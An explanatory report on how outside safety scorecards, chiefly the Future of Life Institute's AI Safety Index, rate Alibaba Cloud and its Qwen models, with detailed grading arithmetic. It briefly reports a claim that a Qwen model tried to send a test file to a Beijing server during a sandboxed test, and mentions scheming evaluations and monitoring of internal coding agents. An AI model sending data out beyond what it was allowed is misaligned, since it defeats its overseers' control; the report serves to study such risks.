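# How outside safety scorecards rate Alibaba Cloud and its Qwen models

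## Who rates Alibaba's AI safety, and what each rating measures

Alibaba Cloud is the cloud-computing business of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Qwen is Alibaba's family of large language models. The company releases many Qwen models with open weights: anyone can download the trained model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Qwen 3, which came out in 2025, learned from about 36 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 119 languages and dialects, according to the technical report quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*. (CRFM is Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

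A safety scorecard compares AI developers, or their models, against a common list of questions about safety or openness. Outsiders make these comparisons partly because developers publish so little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to the specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests without publishing them, but customers have no way to tell whether they did.

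Scorecards are also meant to change behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that competition may reward profit over safety, so public grades should put companies' reputations at stake. There is little sign yet that this works on Alibaba. Five of the nine companies in the July 2026 edition filled in the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, took the turnout as evidence "that they care". Alibaba did not respond. It also did not write the report on its own disclosures that Stanford asks of each company, so Stanford's researchers compiled one.

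### Grades of company practice

The AI Safety Index grades companies as organisations. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators, each a single question about a company's conduct, grouped into six domains such as Risk Assessment. The overall grade reflects the average of the experts' assessments. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, or 0.87 on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), and ranked sixth of nine companies. In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), it also received a D-, with 0.98, and ranked last of eight.

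The experts mostly look at the company's policies and management, including whether it tests for severe risks, whether employees can safely report problems, and what it tells the public. The Index also uses some benchmark results for the models, but it assesses the company far more than the models.

### Counts of disclosures

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much a developer tells the public about its flagship model and the practices around it, with one point for each of 100 indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) gives Alibaba 26 points. The mean across 13 companies was 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

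These points reward disclosure, regardless of what is disclosed. One indicator covers how a developer's data workers are paid and protected, and a developer earns the point even if it discloses that it does not know. A company that admits to poor practice could therefore score higher than a careful one that publishes nothing. Many of the questions, such as where the training data came from and how a web crawler lets sites opt out, are also only loosely related to safety in the sense used by the AI Safety Index.

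Alibaba's low marks on these two scorecards are therefore not fully independent evidence. Both sets of researchers had to work from public material, without the company's help, so what Alibaba leaves unpublished can lower its score on both.

### Ratings of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at the point where a model could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that has reached this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, cites this example in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), its comparison of these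 frameworks. In December 2025, METR found twelve companies with such a policy, none of them Chinese.

A threshold is only useful if someone checks whether the model has reached it. A dangerous-capability evaluation does this by testing whether the model could give real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this a "frontier capability assessment" and includes tests for some kinds of advanced autonomous behaviour.

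Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 51%. The researchers did the study at SaferAI, which had published an earlier round of ratings in 2024, so "SaferAI's ratings" and "the twelve-framework study" come from the same rater.

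The researchers scored the text of each company's framework, so "we will" earns more than "we may consider". They did not score whether companies kept their commitments. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Scoring only the text is why Meta is a point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study but well behind it in the AI Safety Index.

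The study does not include Alibaba. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba neither signed that promise nor published a framework. Its absence does not mean it did better than Cohere, which has the lowest score in the study at 8%. A score of 0% means that a framework never mentions the subject in question, so a company with no framework would in effect score 0%. The AI Safety Index grades Alibaba despite the missing framework, giving it a D- in the Safety Frameworks domain.

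Alibaba may have internal rules that it hasn't published. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can underrate a company that has strong internal practices but documents them poorly, and the Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that spans both the Qwen team and the company's security team. But without a published framework, outsiders can't know in advance which test result would make Alibaba hold back a model, or object afterwards that it broke a commitment.

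### Tests of models

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, is one of two Chinese organisations that test the models themselves. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform gives models a Risk Index, which combines a model's capabilities with how well it is safeguarded in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The group's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, dates version 2.0 of the platform to July 19, 2026. The platform has included Qwen models since its first report in 2025, but it rates individual models and does not grade Alibaba as a company.

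The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run its own safety benchmark since April 2024. The political scientist Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, describes the institute's work in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). In July 2025 CAICT published risk levels for 15 models, nine of them Qwen models. It rated one model "controllable", three low risk, nine medium risk and two high risk. Only four models were rated better than medium risk, so at least five Qwen models were rated medium or high risk. CAICT has since invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July 2026.

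Tests like these depend much less on a company's willingness to share information, since testers can simply download an open-weight model and start. However, they reveal little about the organisation. A model can refuse every dangerous request in a benchmark even if its maker has no safety plan for a more capable successor, and such plans are a large part of what the AI Safety Index grades.

| Rater | What it rates | Scale | Latest edition with results | Alibaba |
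|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, AI Safety Index | Company practice | F to A+ (0 to 4.3) | July 2026 | D-, 0.87; sixth of nine |
| Stanford CRFM, Foundation Model Transparency Index | Public disclosures | 0 to 100 | December 2025 | 26 (mean 41) |
| Stelling and colleagues, SaferAI | Published safety frameworks | 0 to 100% | 2025 | Absent, because it has no published framework |
| Concordia AI, Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Models | Risk Index | Version 2.0, July 2026 | Qwen models tracked since 2025; no company grade |
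| CAICT, as reported by ChinAI | Models | Controllable, low, medium or high risk | July 2025 | Nine Qwen models, at least five at medium or high risk |

Alibaba releases models faster than anyone rates them, so the date of each rating matters. Stanford's score is for Qwen 3, and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026. In October 2026 the AI developer Cohere said that a newer model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed-off environment, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026). Cohere is a competitor, so someone else needs to check the claim. It also came too late to be included in any edition in the table.

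### The organisations behind the ratings

The Future of Life Institute describes itself as an independent nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from transformative technologies. It is also an advocate that, as Axios notes, has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios adds that several of its reviewers share its worries, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj. Commenting on the July 2026 results, Tegmark said AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One reviewer, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University of China, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Zeng graded the Chinese companies differently from the other reviewers.

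This outlook affects what the Index measures. One of its six domains, existential safety, covers a company's preparation to keep control of AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Readers who think that danger is remote will want to give that part of the grade less weight. Mistral, the French developer that came last in July 2026, told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. Alibaba could make the same argument about Qwen, although customers can also remove safety controls from open-weight models.

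Stanford's index is produced by researchers at the university's CRFM and Institute for Human-Centered AI, the MIT Media Lab, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Their stated aim is transparency. Their advisory board differs in outlook from the Future of Life Institute's panel, and includes the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, co-author of a book on "AI snake oil". Readers who distrust warnings of catastrophe have less reason to distrust this index, on which Alibaba also scores poorly.

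SaferAI wants AI companies to manage risk as other dangerous industries do, and chose its criteria to match. It also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which then ranked third of the twelve with 24%. The study discloses this and gives the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check G42's marks.

Concordia AI publishes an annual report on AI safety in China and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It has ties to the Future of Life Institute, so it is not a fully independent Chinese second opinion on the institute's grades. Concordia AI's Brian Tse sits with Tegmark, Russell and Maharaj on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, which sets out principles for testing, deploying and monitoring AI. Concordia AI's tests still provide separate evidence about Qwen because they measure the models directly, but its choice of which dangers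 to measure partly reflects a shared view of AI risk. CAICT is less closely connected to the institute. Its 2026 programme extends to AI smartphones and the platforms on which companies build their models, and it works with China's AI Industry Alliance to get companies to take part.

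## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into a grade

Alibaba Cloud's score of 0.87 is the Future of Life Institute's average of letter grades from a panel of experts. Institute staff gathered facts under each of 37 indicators, and the experts read them and gave each company one letter per domain instead of scoring each indicator. The institute made choices at every step, and some matter most for companies like Alibaba, which publish little and score near the bottom of the scale.

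### The 37 indicators

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers judge |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Whether the company tests its flagship model for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, and whether outsiders test the model or check the results |
| Current Harms | 9 | How the company's models do on four sets of safety benchmarks, and how the company handles privacy, watermarks, tampering with safeguards, serious incidents and military use |
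| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How well the company's published framework identifies risks, sets thresholds, plans safeguards and assigns responsibility |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Whether the company has a credible plan to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability, monitors its own internal use of AI, and does or supports relevant research |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Whether the company's legal structure lets it put safety before profit, and whether employees can safely report problems |
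| Information Sharing | 10 | What the company publishes about how its models should behave, which voluntary commitments it has joined, how it reports incidents, and how it responds to proposed regulation |

Risk Assessment covers tests a company has carried out, while Safety Frameworks covers what it promises to do. A company that has published neither test results nor commitments, such as Alibaba, scores badly in both.

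The institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on serious incidents and military use. The four indicators in the Safety Frameworks domain come from SaferAI, which also shared the evidence it had collected for its own ratings. The institute's reviewers did all the grading, but a company's grade in this domain rests partly on the same evidence as its SaferAI rating.

The index includes Existential Safety because the institute thinks companies urgently need to plan for extreme risks, though the institute acknowledges that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover this subject. A few indicators in Information Sharing reflect a company's opinions or cooperation more than its safety work. One is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe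 and controllable. Another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey.

### The companies

The institute mainly grades companies that have released the most capable models. For this edition, it consulted the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. It also considered whether companies were still investing in advanced AI, and it wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing.

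Alibaba's sixth place is therefore a rank among nine prominent developers. It doesn't show how Alibaba compares with the many smaller companies the institute left out.

### The evidence

The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026, and sent it to the reviewers that day. Most of it was public, including research papers, policies, interviews with executives, benchmark results and the reports that companies publish with their models. Staff preferred companies' own documents to second-hand accounts, but used investigative journalism to cover practices that companies had not disclosed.

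The evidence on Alibaba covers more than one model. For Risk Assessment, staff looked for tests of Qwen 3.5 Max, while the benchmark results in Current Harms come from a preview version of Qwen 3.6 Max. Alibaba's grade therefore rates the company's practice across several releases, not the safety of any one Qwen model.

Staff arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, the sheet has a short explanation of why it matters and a table with an entry for every company. The sheets also summarise relevant rules from the European Union, three US states and China. The institute included these rules as background and did not ask reviewers to grade companies on compliance.

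Where staff found no information, they wrote "Not Mentioned" or something similar, so the same entry could mean that a company had skipped a test or had run it and kept the result private. The institute acknowledges this problem and says it chose indicators on which it could still find meaningful differences between companies. It left out some important practices, such as spending on protecting models from theft, because companies so rarely disclose them.

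### The survey

On April 20 the institute emailed the companies a survey, which gave them a chance to fill such gaps. The institute's description of its method mentions 35 questions, but the form has 34. Of these, 16 are about whistleblowing, nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams, six about outside testing before release, and three about the company's internal use of its models. Most questions are multiple choice, and companies may skip any of them. The institute publishes the answers in full and asks companies not to include confidential information.

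Alibaba did not respond to the survey, which could hurt its grade. Reviewers had no company answers to fill gaps in the public record, and they could also mark Alibaba down on the indicator for survey participation.

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, did respond to the survey. Staff found no public plan from Z.ai for monitoring how its own employees use its models, but the company answered that it logs this use and analyses it for abnormal activity, and that it had held a full emergency drill within the past year. Despite these answers, Z.ai scored 0.88 overall, 0.01 above Alibaba, and received an F in Existential Safety.

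The institute can't verify what companies tell it, so it assumes their official statements are true, which it calls a significant limitation. The assumption helps companies that make many claims about their safety work, because reviewers may give credit for practices that companies describe but mostly don't follow. The assumption probably raised Alibaba's grade less, since Alibaba made few such claims.

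### The reviewers' grades

The Future of Life Institute chose seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They volunteered, according to the institute's two-page summary. Some specialise in machine learning and others in governance, so the institute assigned them domains that suited their expertise, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Reviewers gave each company a letter grade in each domain they assessed, with a plus or minus if needed, and could add a comment.

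The institute gave reviewers a description of each letter grade. In Risk Assessment, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art tests with independent review. A D is for fragmented tests with no outside review, and an F is for no credible assessment. The standards are absolute, so reviewers did not have to spread companies across the scale, and all nine could have passed or failed. Alibaba's D- therefore reflects how it measured up to these standards, as well as where it stands among its competitors.

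The descriptions still leave a lot of room for judgement. Each letter in Risk Assessment also describes a level of harm, with an F for companies where serious harm is "uncontrolled". No letter quite fits a company that publishes no tests but causes little harm, which might happen. In Safety Frameworks, an F is for companies with no credible framework. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek has published a framework, and both signed the same Chinese industry commitments. Yet Alibaba received a D- and DeepSeek an F, partly because reviewers gave Alibaba some credit for its dedicated safety teams.

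Reviewers also decided how much each indicator should count within its domain, so one could base a Current Harms grade mostly on benchmark results while another gave more weight to a serious incident. The institute wanted experts to emphasise what they thought most critical, but acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent.

The index also has no fixed rule for missing data. Meta had no results on the four sets of benchmarks because its new model, Muse Spark, hadn't been tested on them. Meta still received a D- in Current Harms, and outsiders can't tell how much the missing results contributed to that grade.

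### Equal weight for each domain

The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Each domain counts for one sixth, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each one in Governance and Accountability would make up about 4.2% of the overall score, and each one in Information Sharing about 1.7%.

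On the same assumption, the four sets of benchmarks together would make up about 7% of the overall score. This is one reason a company whose models do well in safety tests can still get a poor grade. Alibaba's benchmark results were better than reviewers expected, but they could have only a limited effect on its overall score.

Under equal weighting, Existential Safety counts as much as Current Harms. The institute publishes each domain's grade, so readers who would weight the domains differently can look at Alibaba's C- in Current Harms on its own.

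### How six letters become 0.87

The Future of Life Institute converts the letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale so it can average them. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, and a plus or minus raises or lowers the value by about 0.3. Its web page gives values only for whole letters, while the full report also includes plus and minus grades.

The steps on this scale are uneven. A D- is worth 0.7, so the step from F to D- is more than twice as large as the step from D- to D. Scores for companies near the bottom therefore depend heavily on whether a reviewer thinks thin evidence deserves an F or a D-.

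The table below shows Alibaba's grades in July 2026. The last column gives the range of domain scores that would produce each letter if the institute always rounds down.

| Domain | Alibaba's grade | Value of the letter | Possible domain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | F | 0 | 0 to just under 0.7 |
| Current Harms | C- | 1.7 | 1.7 to just under 2.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | D- | 0.7 | 0.7 to just under 1.0 |
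| Existential Safety | F | 0 | 0 to just under 0.7 |
| Governance and Accountability | D- | 0.7 | 0.7 to just under 1.0 |
| Information Sharing | D | 1.0 | 1.0 to just under 1.3 |
| Average | | 0.68 | 0.68 to just under 1.12 |

Alibaba's six domain grades average 0.68 when converted to numbers, but its published score is 0.87 because the institute averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. For example, if two reviewers gave a company a D (1.0) and a C- (1.7) in one domain, the scorecard would show their average of 1.35 as a D+ (1.3), but the overall score would be calculated with 1.35.

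The institute does not explain how it turns an average into a letter, but its published scores fit the rule that a score earns the highest letter whose value it reaches. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C because a C+ requires 2.3. Its 2.31 in December 2025 earned a C+. In that edition, DeepSeek's 1.02 earned a D and Alibaba's 0.98 earned a D-. Under this rule, any score below 0.7 is an F, including xAI's 0.65.

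This rule is an inference from the numbers, and one sentence in the Future of Life Institute's full report conflicts with it by listing OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C+. That is probably a mistake, because the scorecard in the same report lists OpenAI's grade as a C and marks it as a drop from the previous edition.

Alibaba's scores of 0.98 and 0.87 are both closer to a D than to a D-, so it would have received a D in both editions if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter instead of rounding down.

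The institute also seems to round domain grades down. If it had rounded domain scores to the nearest letter, Z.ai's six grades could have produced an overall score of at most about 0.82, but its published score is 0.88. Rounding down also explains why all nine companies have higher overall scores than the values of their domain letters would give.

If the rule is right, it is much more likely than not that at least one reviewer gave Alibaba a grade better than F in Risk Assessment or Existential Safety, the two domains where its final grade was F. Its overall score of 0.87 means that the six domain scores add up to about 5.2. If every reviewer had given it an F in both domains, the other four scores would have had to make up that whole total. Their letter grades allow a total of just under 5.3, so all four scores would have had to fall only slightly short of the next letter, which is unlikely.

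By the same arithmetic, Alibaba's overall score without the Existential Safety domain would be between 0.90 and 1.04, depending on the unrounded score behind its F in that domain. A reader who rejects the institute's concerns about existential risk would therefore still give Alibaba a D-, or at best a D.

### What outsiders cannot check

Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A D- could mean every reviewer chose a D-, or that some chose an F and others a D+. The institute also doesn't publish the unrounded domain scores or how many reviewers graded each domain.

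Each reviewer has more influence when fewer of them grade a domain. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised Alibaba's grade from a D- to a D, Alibaba's overall score would rise by about 0.017. That is more than the gap between Alibaba and Z.ai, so the order of those two companies means very little.

Alibaba's overall letter is harder to change. Alibaba would need another 0.13 points to rise to a D and would have to lose slightly more than 0.17 to fall to an F. If three reviewers had all given it an F in one domain, they could raise the overall letter to a D by all giving it a D in that domain instead. One reviewer changing a grade slightly could not.

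The reviewers' comments, which the institute quotes anonymously, show that they disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. In Governance and Accountability, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Such differences could lead reviewers to give different grades to the same nearly empty entry, and Alibaba has many such entries.

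The institute also acknowledges that its focus on practices it can observe and document may undervalue a company's safety culture, that the panel can't cover every relevant subject, and that the reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. In Current Harms, the benchmarks and reported incidents leave out harms that are difficult to measure or to trace to one company, such as damage to education or the concentration of power. The institute thinks this domain probably understates the extent of harm. Alibaba got its best grade in this domain, a C-, which may therefore be generous.

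Outsiders can check much of the evidence, however, because the institute publishes the full grading sheets, the survey answers and the descriptions of each letter grade. Anyone who doubts Alibaba's D- can read the same material as the reviewers and follow the links to the original documents.

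## Why Alibaba scores low on risk management and governance

Alibaba received an F in two of the six domains, Risk Assessment and Existential Safety, and a D- in two others, Safety Frameworks and Governance and Accountability. In most of the entries behind these four grades, staff at the Future of Life Institute recorded only that they had found no document or test result. The main exception, and the only evidence of misconduct by Alibaba in these domains, concerns an employee whom the company fired in 2021 after she publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault.

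A blank entry can hurt a grade as much as a bad one, but it doesn't show that Alibaba did no work.

### Risk Assessment: F

The first of this domain's six indicators covers evaluations of dangerous capabilities in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming (a model pursuing its own aims while hiding this from its developers) and manipulation of people. The entry for Alibaba's flagship model, Qwen 3.5 Max, is "Not Mentioned" in all five.

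OpenAI, which received a C+, has a long entry for biological and chemical risk alone. It covers GPT-5.5, the company's flagship when the institute collected its evidence. In one test, the model answered 350 unpublished questions from the biosecurity group SecureBio about problems in virology experiments. In another, it had to troubleshoot 52 laboratory protocols, with three questions on each. OpenAI compared the results of that second test with a baseline of 12 people with PhDs, in which an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. SecureBio and a US government institute also ran their own evaluations. OpenAI treated the model as having reached its "High" threshold for this risk, but not the more serious "Critical" one.

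OpenAI therefore earned its C+ partly by publishing a worrying result. The grade would be the same even if GPT-5.5 were more dangerous in biology than Qwen 3.5 Max. Reviewers rewarded OpenAI for running the tests, describing them and linking the results to a decision about safeguards. Critics can argue that the questions were too easy or that 12 experts were too few, but they have no comparable information about tests of Qwen 3.5 Max.

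The table compares the two companies on all six indicators.

| Indicator | Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max (F) | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (C+) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Not mentioned in any of the five areas | Results in four areas, none on manipulation |
| Elicitation: how hard testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities | Not mentioned | Repeated attempts, software tools, and versions of the model that refuse less |
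| Human uplift trials: experiments on how much the model helps people do harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent review of the company's own evaluations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Outside safety testing before release | No public mention | Tests by five organisations, including US and British government institutes |
| Bug bounties for unsafe model behaviour | No public programme found | $25,000 for the first method that gets past the safeguards on all five of its biology questions |

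Elicitation matters because a model often does worse in a simple test than it would with better tools, more attempts or fewer refusals. A company that reports only the simple test may miss what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

Two of the six rows are blank for all nine companies. None reported a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the Future of Life Institute assessed, and none reported an independent review of its own evaluations. These gaps help explain why even the leaders got only a C+. The difference between Alibaba and OpenAI comes from the other four indicators.

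A company can avoid an F by doing much less than OpenAI. xAI received a D- for its Grok 4.1 model after publishing results from a few benchmarks on biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, deception and sycophancy. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in this work, which included nothing on automated AI research. xAI also reported no outside testing, and its bug bounty excludes unsafe model behaviour. If Alibaba ran similar tests on its next flagship model and published the results, it would probably get a D- too.

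Z.ai also received an F, but on firmer evidence. It said in its survey response that it had not commissioned any outside testing before releasing its GLM-5 model, while staff found no statement from Alibaba about whether it had commissioned such testing.

Alibaba may have done little testing for dangerous capabilities. It probably had no legal duty to run these tests, since the institute's summary of Chinese rules says that no binding national regulation explicitly addresses severe risks from advanced AI or sets out how to assess them. If Alibaba had tested thoroughly, it would also have had good reason to mention it, because customers and foreign governments ask about the safety of Chinese models. This is still a guess, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the grading sheets.

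The lack of published tests matters more because Alibaba releases open weights and can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Outside groups such as Concordia AI can test Qwen models after release and warn people about what they find, but only a test before release can give Alibaba a reason to hold a model back.

### Safety Frameworks: D-

Alibaba has no published framework, but it avoided an F here because reviewers gave it some credit for signing a set of Chinese industry commitments and having dedicated safety teams.

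The institute's grading sheet splits this domain's four indicators into 13 rows. For Alibaba, staff filled seven rows with lines from the commitments published by CAICT, which DeepSeek and Z.ai also signed, and wrote "Not applicable" in the other six. Those six include the rows on measurable thresholds, audits and independent oversight, the parts of a framework that make it possible to hold a company to what it promises.

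Google DeepMind's framework, which earned a C, uses measurable thresholds to link a model's capabilities to levels of security against theft. It recommends a fairly basic level of protection for a model that could give substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon, and a much higher level for one that could automate AI research. Reviewers criticised the company for not making clear who has the final decision. But because the thresholds are measurable, an outsider can compare the framework with a new model's test results and ask whether Google DeepMind took the steps it had described.

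The commitments Alibaba signed are too vague for anyone to check whether it kept them. They ask companies to set "realistic safety risk baselines", for example, but let each company decide what those are. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". Future of Life Institute staff had added a similar note to the sheet, calling the commitments "just for reference", so the reviewer may have been repeating the staff's view. The criticism is reasonable either way, because signing the commitments doesn't show that Alibaba followed them.

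Signing commitments alone seems to have earned very little credit, since DeepSeek got an F with the same commitments. Mistral, which signed the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework but didn't publish one, also got an F. Credit for safety teams probably raised Alibaba and Z.ai, the two companies that got a D- without a framework, above an F.

There is little evidence for Alibaba's teams, however. In the row on safety culture, staff described Z.ai's Safety Center, which has more than ten technical employees and works on problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), but Alibaba's entry is "Not applicable". The institute's summary credits Alibaba with a safety strategy that spans two teams, but this domain's sheet doesn't include their size or whether either can delay a release. Reviewers may have drawn on another sheet or on their own knowledge. Missing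 evidence may have hurt Alibaba's score less here than it did in Risk Assessment.

This generosity did not change Alibaba's overall grade, which would still have been a D- if every reviewer had given it an F in this domain. Its overall score would have fallen by 0.12 to 0.17, to between 0.70 and 0.75.

Having a framework does not guarantee good conduct. Reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for instance, once committed to pause whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but its current commitment is weaker and depends partly on what its competitors do. Critics could spot the change because both versions are public. If Alibaba had a similar internal rule and dropped it, outsiders would probably never find out.

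Anthropic still received a B-, the best grade in the domain. The institute's reviewers rated a detailed framework with a broken promise above no framework at all. That seems right for a grade about published frameworks, but it means Alibaba's D- is weak evidence that it would behave worse than Anthropic in an emergency.

### Existential Safety: F

Six of the nine companies, including Meta, received an F in this domain, and none scored above a D+. Axios also describes it as the industry's weakest category. Alibaba's F here therefore distinguishes it less from other companies than its F in Risk Assessment does.

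Staff at the Future of Life Institute found no public strategy for existential safety at Alibaba and no plan to monitor the company's internal use of its models. They found four relevant research papers and noted that Alibaba's open-weight releases help outside safety researchers, but they found no mentoring programme or research grants for those researchers.

#### What Alibaba would have had to show

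The institute sets a demanding standard for a good strategy. A company should have a detailed technical plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control, including ways to detect a model that is working against its developers and a procedure for responding to serious warning signs. It should say when it would stop developing or releasing a model. It should plan to defend its systems against terrorists and hostile states, and to prevent its own insiders from using a very powerful AI to seize political power. It should also explain how to share the benefits if AI replaces a large part of the workforce.

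No company has a plan like this. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to the institute, those three scored higher only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Staff also looked for numerical limits on the risk of losing control of an AI system and found none at any of the nine companies.

This domain also covers how companies monitor their own use of AI models. Companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, and may let it write code or run experiments with access to important systems. OpenAI has described using another AI model to review its internal coding agents' actions and written reasoning, and to alert employees to suspicious actions. The scorecard's staff found no public plan of any kind from Alibaba for such monitoring, and Alibaba did not use the survey to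 describe one.

Alibaba did better on research than its F suggests. The institute counted papers on subjects such as understanding a model's internal workings, supervising very capable models and testing for dangerous abilities.

| Company | Safety papers counted, 2023 to May 2026 | Grade in Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 28 | D+ |
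| Meta | 9 | F |
| Alibaba | 4 | F |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI, Z.ai | 0 each | F |

Alibaba published one of its papers in 2024, two in 2025 and one in the first five months of 2026. This is a small output for a company that makes some of the world's most widely used open-weight models, but it puts Alibaba ahead of four of the other companies. The count began as one researcher's tracker, and the institute added Alibaba and the other companies with few or no papers. Staff could have missed papers, especially any published only in Chinese, and the count doesn't measure their quality.

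Meta's grade suggests that Alibaba would have to do a lot more to get out of the F range. Meta got an F even though it published more than twice as many papers, added loss of control to its safety framework and promised to assess the risks of using its models internally. A short statement of principles would be unlikely to change Alibaba's grade.

#### The charge of "complete passivity"

In its recommendations to Alibaba, the institute criticises the company's approach to these risks, calling it "complete passivity" to rely entirely on government guidance when dealing with highly advanced AI.

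A good argument for this is that a developer usually learns what a new model can do before any regulator does, so a company that waits for instructions could miss the period when precautions are easiest to take. The institute also found no binding Chinese rules on this subject, so a company that only follows binding rules would have nothing specific to follow. Chinese leaders and an official governance framework call for AI to stay under human control, but they don't specify how.

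The evidence that this describes Alibaba is weak. The institute uses the same words in its recommendations to Z.ai and DeepSeek, and it doesn't say which company the reviewer had in mind. The sheet for this domain doesn't quote anyone at Alibaba saying that the company leaves such risks to the government. Staff recorded only that they had found no public strategy. "Complete" is also an exaggeration, because Alibaba's four papers show that at least some of its researchers work on relevant problems, and nothing in the sheet suggests that a regulator ordered them to.

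Alibaba has published a little safety research but no plan. That is enough to explain the F under the institute's definition of the grade, but it doesn't show that the company has decided to do nothing.

### Governance and Accountability: D-

This domain has one indicator on company structure and three on whistleblowing. Whistleblowers matter for AI safety because employees may be the only people who know that a company has ignored a bad test result or misled a regulator.

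#### Company structure

The Future of Life Institute looked for legal arrangements that let a company put safety ahead of profit, and it lists Alibaba's structure only as "For-profit company". Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. It also has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board.

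Most of the companies in the Index have an ordinary corporate structure, and having one isn't misconduct. Google DeepMind and Meta have much the same entry as Alibaba, but received a C- and a D+. Alibaba's structure may have kept it from a high grade, but it doesn't explain a grade as low as a D-.

#### The missing whistleblower policy

Staff found no public whistleblower policy at Alibaba, but they did find a Code of Ethics that refers to one. Under the code, employees are to report violations of the law or company rules to a compliance officer, and the company promises not to retaliate. Staff linked to a copy from a 2014 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, made years before the first Qwen model.

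The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, including whether employees can report anonymously and how the company investigates complaints. Alibaba averaged 0.5. Anthropic scored highest with 5.7, followed by Google with 5.6 and OpenAI with 5.4. DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero.

Alibaba earned points on only six of the 29 items. Its highest score was a 7, for the range of problems employees can report. Its promise not to retaliate earned a 2 because the institute wanted a list of forbidden reprisals and specific protections. Alibaba scored zero on all four items about AI, including one on protection for employees who report that the company has deceived outside evaluators.

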